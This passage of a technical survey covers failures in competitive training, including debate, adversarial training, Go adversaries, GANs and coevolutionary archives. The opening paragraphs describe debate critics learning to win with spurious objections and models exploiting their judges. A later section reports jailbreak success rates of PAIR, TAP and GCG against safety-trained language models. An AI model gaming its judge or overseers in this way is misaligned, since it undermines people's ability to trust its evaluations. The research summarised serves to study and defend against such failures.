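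They describe a similar result from concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, whose critic also learned to win with spurious objections. The generator's accuracy still rose, so one role can make real progress while the other learns an uninformative style. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) lists preventing exploitation of the judge as an open problem. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, argues that training a model with itself as the judge doesn't solve this problem and fails structurally, because the model's verdict on an answer it has been shown does not track whether the answer is correct.

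### Prover-estimator debate

Even a perfect judge can't help if neither debater can find the flaw in an argument. Suppose a number is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but finding its factors is impractical. A dishonest debater can claim that it is prime, split the possible factors into ranges, and claim for each range that it contains no factor. Both debaters know that one of these claims is false, but the honest one can only guess which to challenge.

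*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the opponent's job to estimating probabilities. The prover splits a claim into parts, and the opponent, called the estimator, gives a probability that each part is true. The prover then chooses which part to examine next and is rewarded for correctly saying whether the estimate for that part is too high or too low. If one of ten parts is false and nobody can tell which, the estimator can give each part a 90% probability. The prover has no good way to find an error in those estimates, so it gains almost nothing by hiding the flaw.

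The main equilibrium result concerns a prover that commits to a strategy first and an estimator that then responds as well as it can (a Stackelberg equilibrium). At any such equilibrium, even an approximate one, the prover's answers are correct with probability greater than 1 − 5*ε*, where *ε* is a small number. This requires that the prover can answer every part of an honest argument. The argument must also be stable, meaning that if each part has at most a small probability *p* of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability *ρp* of changing, for some fixed number *ρ*. (A 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem, caused by an earlier definition of stability.)

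The proof does not cover how to train the players. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that developers can use standard methods that converge to Stackelberg equilibria, but this assumes that the methods will converge for language models. The required precision is also high. If *d* is the depth of the argument, each player's payoff must be within *ε*/*ρ*^(*d*+1) of the best it could get. With *ρ* = 4, *d* = 3 and *ε* = 0.01, that is about 0.00004, in a game whose final round alone can be worth up to 1.

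Guan and Hou (*When Debate Fails*, 2026) trained small Llama models (1, 3 and 8 billion parameters) to play a version of this game about long reading passages. They trained the estimator to give accurate probabilities and the prover to exploit its mistakes. In the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover hardly changed. The larger models showed no clear improvement either, and in a sample debate the prover's subclaims were barely related.

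Guan and Hou's experiment shows that small models failed to learn this game, which is a weaker result than finding that training leads to a bad equilibrium. They conclude that the game's incentives do not reliably produce equilibria that models can learn. They also describe the players as converging to degenerate strategies, but the prover barely changed, so it did not converge.

### Adversarial training and the *xy* game

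In adversarial training, a defender adjusts its parameters *θ* to minimise a loss *L*(*θ*, *a*), while an attacker chooses an input *a* to maximise it. For example, the attacker might look for small changes to an image that make the defender misclassify it. If the attacker always found the worst input, every reduction in the loss would improve the defender's worst case. Real attackers find only some of the bad inputs, and they change as the defender does. *Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security* (O'Reilly, Toutouh and colleagues, 2020) lists disengagement, cycling, overspecialisation and forgetting as risks when attackers and defenders of computer networks evolve together.

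A game with two numbers shows how this can go wrong even when both players always move in the right direction. One player chooses *x* to make the product *xy* as small as possible, and the other chooses *y* to make it as large as possible. The equilibrium is at (0,0). Suppose both players take a gradient step of size 0.1 at the same moment. Then *x* becomes *x* − 0.1*y* and *y* becomes *y* + 0.1*x*, and their new squared distance from the equilibrium is

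(*x* − 0.1*y*)² + (*y* + 0.1*x*)² = 1.01(*x*² + *y*²).

The squared distance grows by 1% a step. After 100 steps it is about 2.70 times as large (1.01¹⁰⁰), so the players are about 1.64 times as far from the equilibrium as when they began. They spiral outwards, circling the equilibrium about once every 63 steps. Smaller steps make the spiral tighter but don't reverse it. If the players take turns instead of moving together, they circle at a roughly constant distance.

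This game is also a simple generative adversarial network, or GAN. In a GAN, a method introduced in 2014, a generator makes fake data and a discriminator is trained to distinguish it from real data. Suppose every real example is the number 0, the generator always produces the number *x*, and the discriminator multiplies its input by *y* to get a score. The discriminator is trained to score fakes higher than real examples, and the difference between the two scores is *xy*. Real GANs are far more complicated, and designers often add terms that damp the rotation, so this example shows how a GAN can cycle but not how often that happens.

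GANs can also disengage. In the original zero-sum version, the discriminator gives each fake a probability *D* of being real, and the generator is trained to minimise log(1 − *D*). The discriminator computes *D* from a raw score *s* as 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)), so the slope of the generator's loss with respect to *s* is −*D*. A small increase in *s* therefore lowers the loss by about half that amount when *D* is 0.5, but by only about a thousandth of it when *D* is 0.001, so the generator learns almost nothing from a nearly perfect discriminator.

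In the numbers game, the losing population drifted at random once its scores became identical, whereas a generator with no gradient stops changing. A common fix, which makes the game no longer zero-sum, is to have the generator maximise log *D* instead. The slope of this objective is 1 − *D*, which is close to 1 when the fakes are bad.

### New attacks on Go programs

KataGo is a superhuman Go program that learned by self-play. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary against a fixed copy of it, and the adversary won about 97% of its games. It was not a strong player, and amateurs could beat it. It won because KataGo misjudges whether groups of stones connected in a ring are safe from capture. (Researchers call this a "cyclic" attack because of the ring, which has nothing to do with cycling between strategies.)

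In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with such rings. KataGo gradually became immune to the original adversary, but Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further and it started winning again. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested this defence after more training, along with two others. The second defence alternated between training an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the network's design caused the weakness.

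| Defence | New adversary | Defender's search per move (visits) | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, to December 2023 | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions, to December 2023 | A different kind of attack | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions, to May 2024 | Ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Trained on from earlier rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Trained separately | 512 | 81% |
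| Nine rounds | Trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

None of the defences held against every new adversary, though they made attacks take more computing power, and a deeper search often helped. The adversary trained separately against the nine-round defender needed less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defender. Because the vision transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is the cause. A program that only plays copies of itself may never meet an opponent that exploits a mistake they all share.

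In the nine-round experiment, Tseng and colleagues played every attacker against every defender, much as in a CIAO plot. With a modest amount of search, each defender usually beat all the attackers from earlier rounds, and attackers also did well against earlier defenders. These results fit steady progress and show no sign of cycling, but a newly trained adversary still won 81% of its games against the final defender at 512 visits, so beating past attackers had not made the defender robust.

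The failure looks more like overspecialisation. The defenders had learned to handle only particular versions of the ring, and the new attacks were mostly variations on it that people find no harder to defend against than the original. Finding new attacks also took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them, which limited how many versions the defenders could encounter.

### Attackers and defenders in language models

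Language model developers have a similar problem, because a model trained to refuse one set of harmful requests may still comply when someone disguises them differently. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) introduced Self-RedTeam, which trains an attacker and a defender together by self-play, so neither trains against a fixed opponent. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) introduced another joint method, AdvGame, and compared the two. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded for three established automated methods (PAIR, TAP and GCG) and for AdvGame's own trained attacker.

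| Attack | Original model | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% |
| TAP | 48.8% | 40.3% | 10.0% |
| GCG | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% |
| AdvGame's attacker | 55.6% | 40.9% | 11.3% |

Both methods made the model safer against all four attacks. AdvGame did much better than Self-RedTeam against PAIR and TAP, which write readable prompts, the kind of attack it was mainly designed to stop, but slightly worse against GCG. A defence can therefore help a lot against one kind of attack and less against another. This is consistent with overspecialisation, but some attacks may also be harder to stop than others.

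PAIR, TAP and GCG come from outside the training game, so the results against them are better evidence of progress than AdvGame's 11.3% against the attacker it trained with. But none of these four attacks involved training a new attacker against the finished defender, which is how Tseng and colleagues broke the defences in Go. We can infer from Go that these language models would fail the same test, but the comparison neither confirms this nor rules it out.

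## What do archives, solution concepts and other remedies achieve?

The Go defenders lost to attacks they had never faced. Competing learners can also forget how to beat opponents they once beat, and the obvious remedy is to keep those opponents. In the 1990s Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew proposed a "hall of fame", an archive of the best player from every generation. New candidates play against past champions as well as current opponents, so a candidate that has lost an old skill gets a lower score.

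### Predator and prey robots

*Co-evolving predator and prey robots* (Nolfi and Floreano, 1998) tested this idea in simulations of a small wheeled robot. The predator had a camera. The prey could drive twice as fast but sensed only things within 3 or 4 centimetres. The predator won if it touched the prey within the time limit, and otherwise the prey won. Two populations of 100 evolved for 100 generations, and the researchers ran each experiment ten times.

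At first, each robot faced the best opponents from the ten preceding generations. On average, neither side got better at beating the full range of opponents from the run. Predators alternated between chasing and lying in wait, while prey alternated between hiding near a wall and moving fast. Chasers caught hidden prey, fast prey outran chasers, waiting predators caught fast prey that came close, and hidden prey never came close to a waiting predator. In the best run, the prey started moving fast in generation 21, stopped 15 generations later, and rediscovered the strategy in generations 58 and 98. This is much clearer evidence of cycling than a tartan plot, because the researchers could see the same behaviour return. Facing opponents from the last ten generations did not prevent the cycling, presumably because a strategy could go unused for longer than that.

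Nolfi and Floreano then drew each robot's ten opponents at random from an archive of all earlier generations. Both sides improved over the run, and strategies lasted long enough for evolution to refine them. When robots from the two experiments competed, those evolved with the archive were generally harder to beat, but their advantage was smaller than expected from their progress against their own ancestors.

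The archive looked less useful once the prey had a camera too. Both sides then improved even without the archive. Adding it further raised their scores against opponents from their own run, but robots evolved without it tended to beat robots evolved with it in direct contests.

One likely reason is that a growing archive dilutes the influence of current opponents. When a robot's ten opponents are drawn evenly from 100 generations, on average only one comes from the latest ten. As that share shrinks, the search becomes more like ordinary evolution against a fixed test.

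### Historical and global progress

*The Road to Everywhere* (Miconi, 2007) distinguishes three kinds of progress. Players make local progress when they do better than earlier players against current opponents, historical progress when they do better against all opponents met so far, and global progress when they do better against all possible opponents. Selection on relative fitness directly rewards only local progress. An archive also rewards historical progress, but no algorithm can directly reward global progress, because that would require testing players against opponents that have not been found yet.

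Miconi concludes from the robots with cameras that an archive can improve historical progress while harming global progress. This is plausible, but the evidence comes only from the best robots of ten runs of each kind, and the results varied widely between runs. Miconi and Channon recommend testing champions against champions from separate runs in *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*. In such a test, each champion faces opponents that its ancestors never met, whereas a CIAO plot can show only historical progress.

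Simione and Nolfi build a similar check into training in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (2019). They keep 80 predators and 80 prey, but train only ten robots from one population against ten from the other at a time. After 100 generations, they test the ten trained robots and the original 80 against all 80 opponents, and keep the best 80 of the 90. Robots that improved only against their ten training opponents tend to drop out, much as a separate test set exposes a model that has memorised its training data. They report that this produced long-term global progress, which earlier experiments of this kind had not shown.

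### Choosing a solution concept

A solution concept is a rule that determines which candidates, or mixtures of them, count as solutions. Sevan Ficici argued that researchers had often left this rule unstated. Even then, an algorithm's methods of selection and storage favour some kinds of player over others, and may not favour the kind its designer wanted. *Improving Coevolution by Random Sampling* (Jaśkowski, Liskowski and colleagues, 2013) summarises Ficici's view that the solution concept is part of the problem's definition, and that an algorithm must implement the intended one to avoid the pathologies.

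Their own experiments with the board game Othello show how much the choice matters. They compared training against random opponents with training against coevolving ones, using a million games per run and 120 runs per method. Players trained on random opponents averaged 86.5% against new random players, compared with 80.3% for players from a single coevolving population. But in a tournament among the trained players, those trained on random opponents were among the worst, because they played well against mediocre opponents but poorly against strong ones. In a hybrid method, each candidate played half its games against random opponents and half against a separate population that evolved to tell candidates apart. These players averaged 86.4% against random opponents and did better against strong ones.

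The 86.5% is an estimate of expected utility, a player's average score against all possible opponents. Maximum expected utility is the solution concept closest to the everyday idea of the best player, but a search can average only over the opponents it has tried. Suppose player A beats two of the first three opponents and player B beats the other one, so the search ranks A first. Only B beats the next two, which puts B ahead by three wins to two. Only A beats the two after that, so A leads by four to three. The search has switched from A to B and back again, even though it kept every result. Ficici (2005), in *Monotonic solution concepts in coevolution*, shows that the solution concept behind conventional coevolution cannot guarantee steady improvement, even for an algorithm that keeps everything it has found.

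A Nash equilibrium avoids this problem. In a symmetric zero-sum game, a mixture of known strategies is an equilibrium among them if none of them beats it. Once the search finds and keeps a strategy that beats the mixture, the mixture can never qualify again. The search therefore won't return to a solution it has replaced, but each new solution won't necessarily win more games than the last. An equilibrium may also do little to exploit weak opponents. For example, choosing rock, paper and scissors equally often only breaks even on average against someone who always plays rock.

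The Pareto-optimal set avoids averaging. It contains every player that no other player dominates, where one player dominates another if it does at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one. Miconi notes that this concept also prevents backtracking under certain conditions. But each of two players often beats an opponent the other can't, so neither dominates. In some experiments by Ficici and Jordan Pollack, more than 75% of all players explored belonged to the set.

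### Archives built for each concept

Edwin de Jong designed the Incremental Pareto-Coevolution Archive (IPCA) to search for the Pareto-optimal set. It stores both players and the tests that distinguish them. As Miconi describes it, a new player enters only if no stored player beats all the tests that the new player beats. A new test enters only if a newly admitted player beats it and no previously stored player does. For example, if the only stored player beats tests 1 and 2 but not test 3, a new player that beats tests 2 and 3 enters the archive, and so does test 3.

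De Jong's MaxSolve aims for maximum expected utility by favouring players that beat the most tests. It may discard a player that would have beaten more of the tests still to come. De Jong answers that enough further search will eventually reveal such a player's value, but Miconi objects that this could require exploring most of the possible opponents first. Jaśkowski and colleagues also point out that guarantees of steady improvement usually require an archive that can grow without limit, so the version of MaxSolve with a size limit has no such guarantee.

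The Nash memory, which Ficici and Pollack introduced in 2003, stores the strategies in the current equilibrium mixture and some that have dropped out of it. Rock-paper-scissors shows why the way a search uses its archive matters. Suppose a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and the search has found rock and then paper.

| Next move | Score against paper | Score against half rock, half paper | Score against one third of each move |
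|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Paper | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Scissors | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A search that answers only its latest player goes from paper to scissors, then to rock, then to paper again, and cycles for ever.

Suppose a search for rock-paper-scissors players has found rock and then paper. If it next looks for the best response to an equal mixture of the two, it chooses paper again, because paper scores 0.5 and scissors scores 0. If the archive ignores duplicates, the search stops there and never finds scissors. If the archive keeps every copy, paper gains weight until scissors becomes the better response. With three copies of paper and one of rock, scissors scores 0.5 and paper 0.25. The version that keeps every copy is called fictitious play. Over time its archive approaches one third of each move, although the latest move keeps changing.

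A search can solve rock-paper-scissors quickly by repeatedly adding the best response to the equilibrium of its archive. If it starts with rock, it first adds paper. Paper beats rock, so the equilibrium of those two is to play only paper, and the search adds scissors. The equilibrium of all three is to play each a third of the time. No move averages more than 0 against that mixture, so the search stops. This works only because the archive still contains rock. If the search had discarded rock when it found paper, the equilibrium after it found scissors would have been to play only scissors, and the search would have added rock again as if it were new.

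### Archives in modern systems

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, applies the same idea to neural networks. It plays the stored networks against each other, calculates a mixture of them from the results, and trains a new network against that mixture. It then adds the new network to the archive and repeats. If the mixture is a Nash equilibrium and every new player is a true best response, the procedure eventually reaches an equilibrium of any finite zero-sum game. With neural networks, however, training may fail to find a better response even when one exists. The three methods that outperformed self-play in Balduzzi and colleagues' Blotto and Lotto experiments were versions of PSRO.

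DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached the top human league in the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019, used a more elaborate archive. Its main agents trained against themselves and past players, playing more often against those they found hard to beat. Other agents, called exploiters, trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the whole population of agents. In the developers' ablation tests, which removed parts of the system, plain self-play produced an agent that had a high Elo rating but was more likely to lose to its own past versions. Adding exploiters made the main agents stronger. *Theoretical Guarantees for the Retention of Strict Nash Equilibria by Coevolutionary Algorithms* (Benford and Lehre, 2025) still lists AlphaStar among systems in which researchers have observed pathologies such as cycling or instability.

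In Core War, programs called warriors share a simulated computer's memory and try to make each other crash. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used language models to evolve warriors, training each new one against all the earlier ones. This is essentially a hall of fame in which a language model supplies the mutations. The warriors became generally robust, and those from separate runs came to behave alike. Each run had its own archive, so the similarity did not come from facing the same opponents. The runs may have found the same good general strategy, but the warriors could also be more alike because language models wrote them all.

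### Keeping the contest close

An archive is only a partial answer to disengagement. Older and easier opponents may give the weaker side something to learn from, but the stronger side still beats everyone. Reduced virulence instead changes what the stronger side gets for winning. Let *x* be a player's score divided by the highest score in its population, and let *v* be a setting between 0.5 and 1. In Cartlidge's thesis, the player's fitness is

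*f* = 2*x*/*v* − *x*²/*v*².

Fitness is highest when *x* equals *v*. Suppose *v* is 0.75 and the best player wins all five of its contests. Its fitness is 2.67 − 1.78, or 0.89. A player that wins four has a fitness of about 1.00, and one that wins three has 0.96, so both leave more offspring than the player that wins all five.

In the numbers game, this setting kept the populations engaged even when nine in ten of one side's mutations produced a one. Turning it on after the populations had disengaged did nothing, because every player on the stronger side had the same score and therefore the same fitness. Lower values of *v* also reduced performance when Cartlidge used a single population that competed against itself, and so could not disengage in the same way. Its average reached 99.1 out of 100 with ordinary scoring, 94.8 with *v* at 0.75 and 75.1 with *v* at 0.5.

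The best value of *v* depends on how lopsided the contest is, which may change during a run. A later version of reduced virulence adjusts *v* automatically. *Substitution of the Fittest* (Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge, 2021) proposes a method with no parameters to tune. When the gap between the two populations' average scores widens, the method replaces some of the leading side's best players with copies of its worst, and some of the trailing side's worst with copies of its best. It kept populations engaged better than the self-adjusting version of reduced virulence and found solutions about as well. But it too has no effect once one side wins every contest, because it then makes no substitutions, and Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge say that nobody has found a general remedy for the pathologies.

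Ficici and Pollack's "friendly competitor" (1998) adds a third population. Each test faces a friendly player and a hostile one, and scores well if the friendly player succeeds and the hostile one fails. A test earns nothing if it is impossible, because both players fail, or trivial, because both succeed. However, this can change the goal of the game. In the coin-guessing game, a fair coin is ideal for the generator, but a friendly predictor can't guess it any better than a hostile one, so the generator would earn no reward for producing it.

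PAIRED, which Michael Dennis and colleagues introduced in 2020, applies a similar idea to training environments such as mazes. One agent designs a maze, and two others, the designer's ally and the agent in training, try to solve it. The designer's reward is the regret, which is the ally's score minus the score of the agent in training. If the ally scores 0.8 and the agent in training scores 0.3, the designer gets 0.5. If the maze has no exit, both score 0 and the designer gets nothing. This discourages impossible mazes without anyone having to define a suitable level of difficulty. But the regret is also zero when both agents fail a maze that a better agent could solve, so the method depends on the ally finding solutions that the agent in training misses.

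### Holding on to an equilibrium

Even if a search finds an equilibrium, mutation may destroy it. Benford and Lehre prove results about when two populations will keep a strict Nash equilibrium, at which any player who changes strategy alone does worse. They track the share of all possible pairings between the populations in which both players are at the equilibrium. An algorithm is stable if, starting from a share of at least *γ*, it is overwhelmingly likely to stay above *γ* for a time that grows exponentially with population size. Let *q* be the probability that mutation leaves both members of a selected pair unchanged.

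For games with a single solution, in which players are sufficiently long strings of binary digits, no method of selection is stable under standard mutation if *q* is less than *γ*. Even if selection always picked the equilibrium pair, mutation would spoil too many of the copies. For an algorithm that repeatedly compares two random pairs and selects one, Benford and Lehre prove stability in any game with a single strict equilibrium, provided that

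*q* > 1/(3√*γ* − 2*γ*)².

If *γ* is 9/16, *q* must be above 0.79. For players with 100 binary digits each, this means each digit can flip with a probability of at most about 0.12%. In simulations of three games with populations of 10,000, the boundary between stability and instability fell between the limits Benford and Lehre had derived for zero-sum games.

The guarantee has significant gaps. When *γ* is a quarter or less, the formula requires *q* to be greater than 1, which is impossible, so the guarantee doesn't protect an equilibrium that only one pair of players has just discovered. It also doesn't cover rock-paper-scissors, because an equilibrium that mixes several moves is not strict.

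### Failures that remain

No archive can test a player against a strategy that nobody has found yet, as the new attacks on KataGo showed. Exploiters and separate runs widen the range of opponents, but only with strategies that some search has already found. Similarly, the filters and guides used in language-model self-play screen only for faults that somebody has thought to check for.

Archives are also little help in a mediocre stable state if all the stored players share the same bad habit. For example, if every past champion deliberately loses as Black, players won't learn to defend by playing against them. Few methods target this problem. Cartlidge had some success by combining reduced virulence with techniques that preserve variety. One such technique, competitive fitness sharing, divides the credit for beating an opponent among all the players who beat it. If twenty players beat the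 same opponent, each gets a twentieth of a point, whereas the only player to beat an opponent gets a full point. This rewards skills that the rest of the population lacks.

Variety may not be enough if the game itself rewards poor play, as when a debate judge prefers vague arguments. An algorithm that reliably keeps equilibria would then preserve the vague style.
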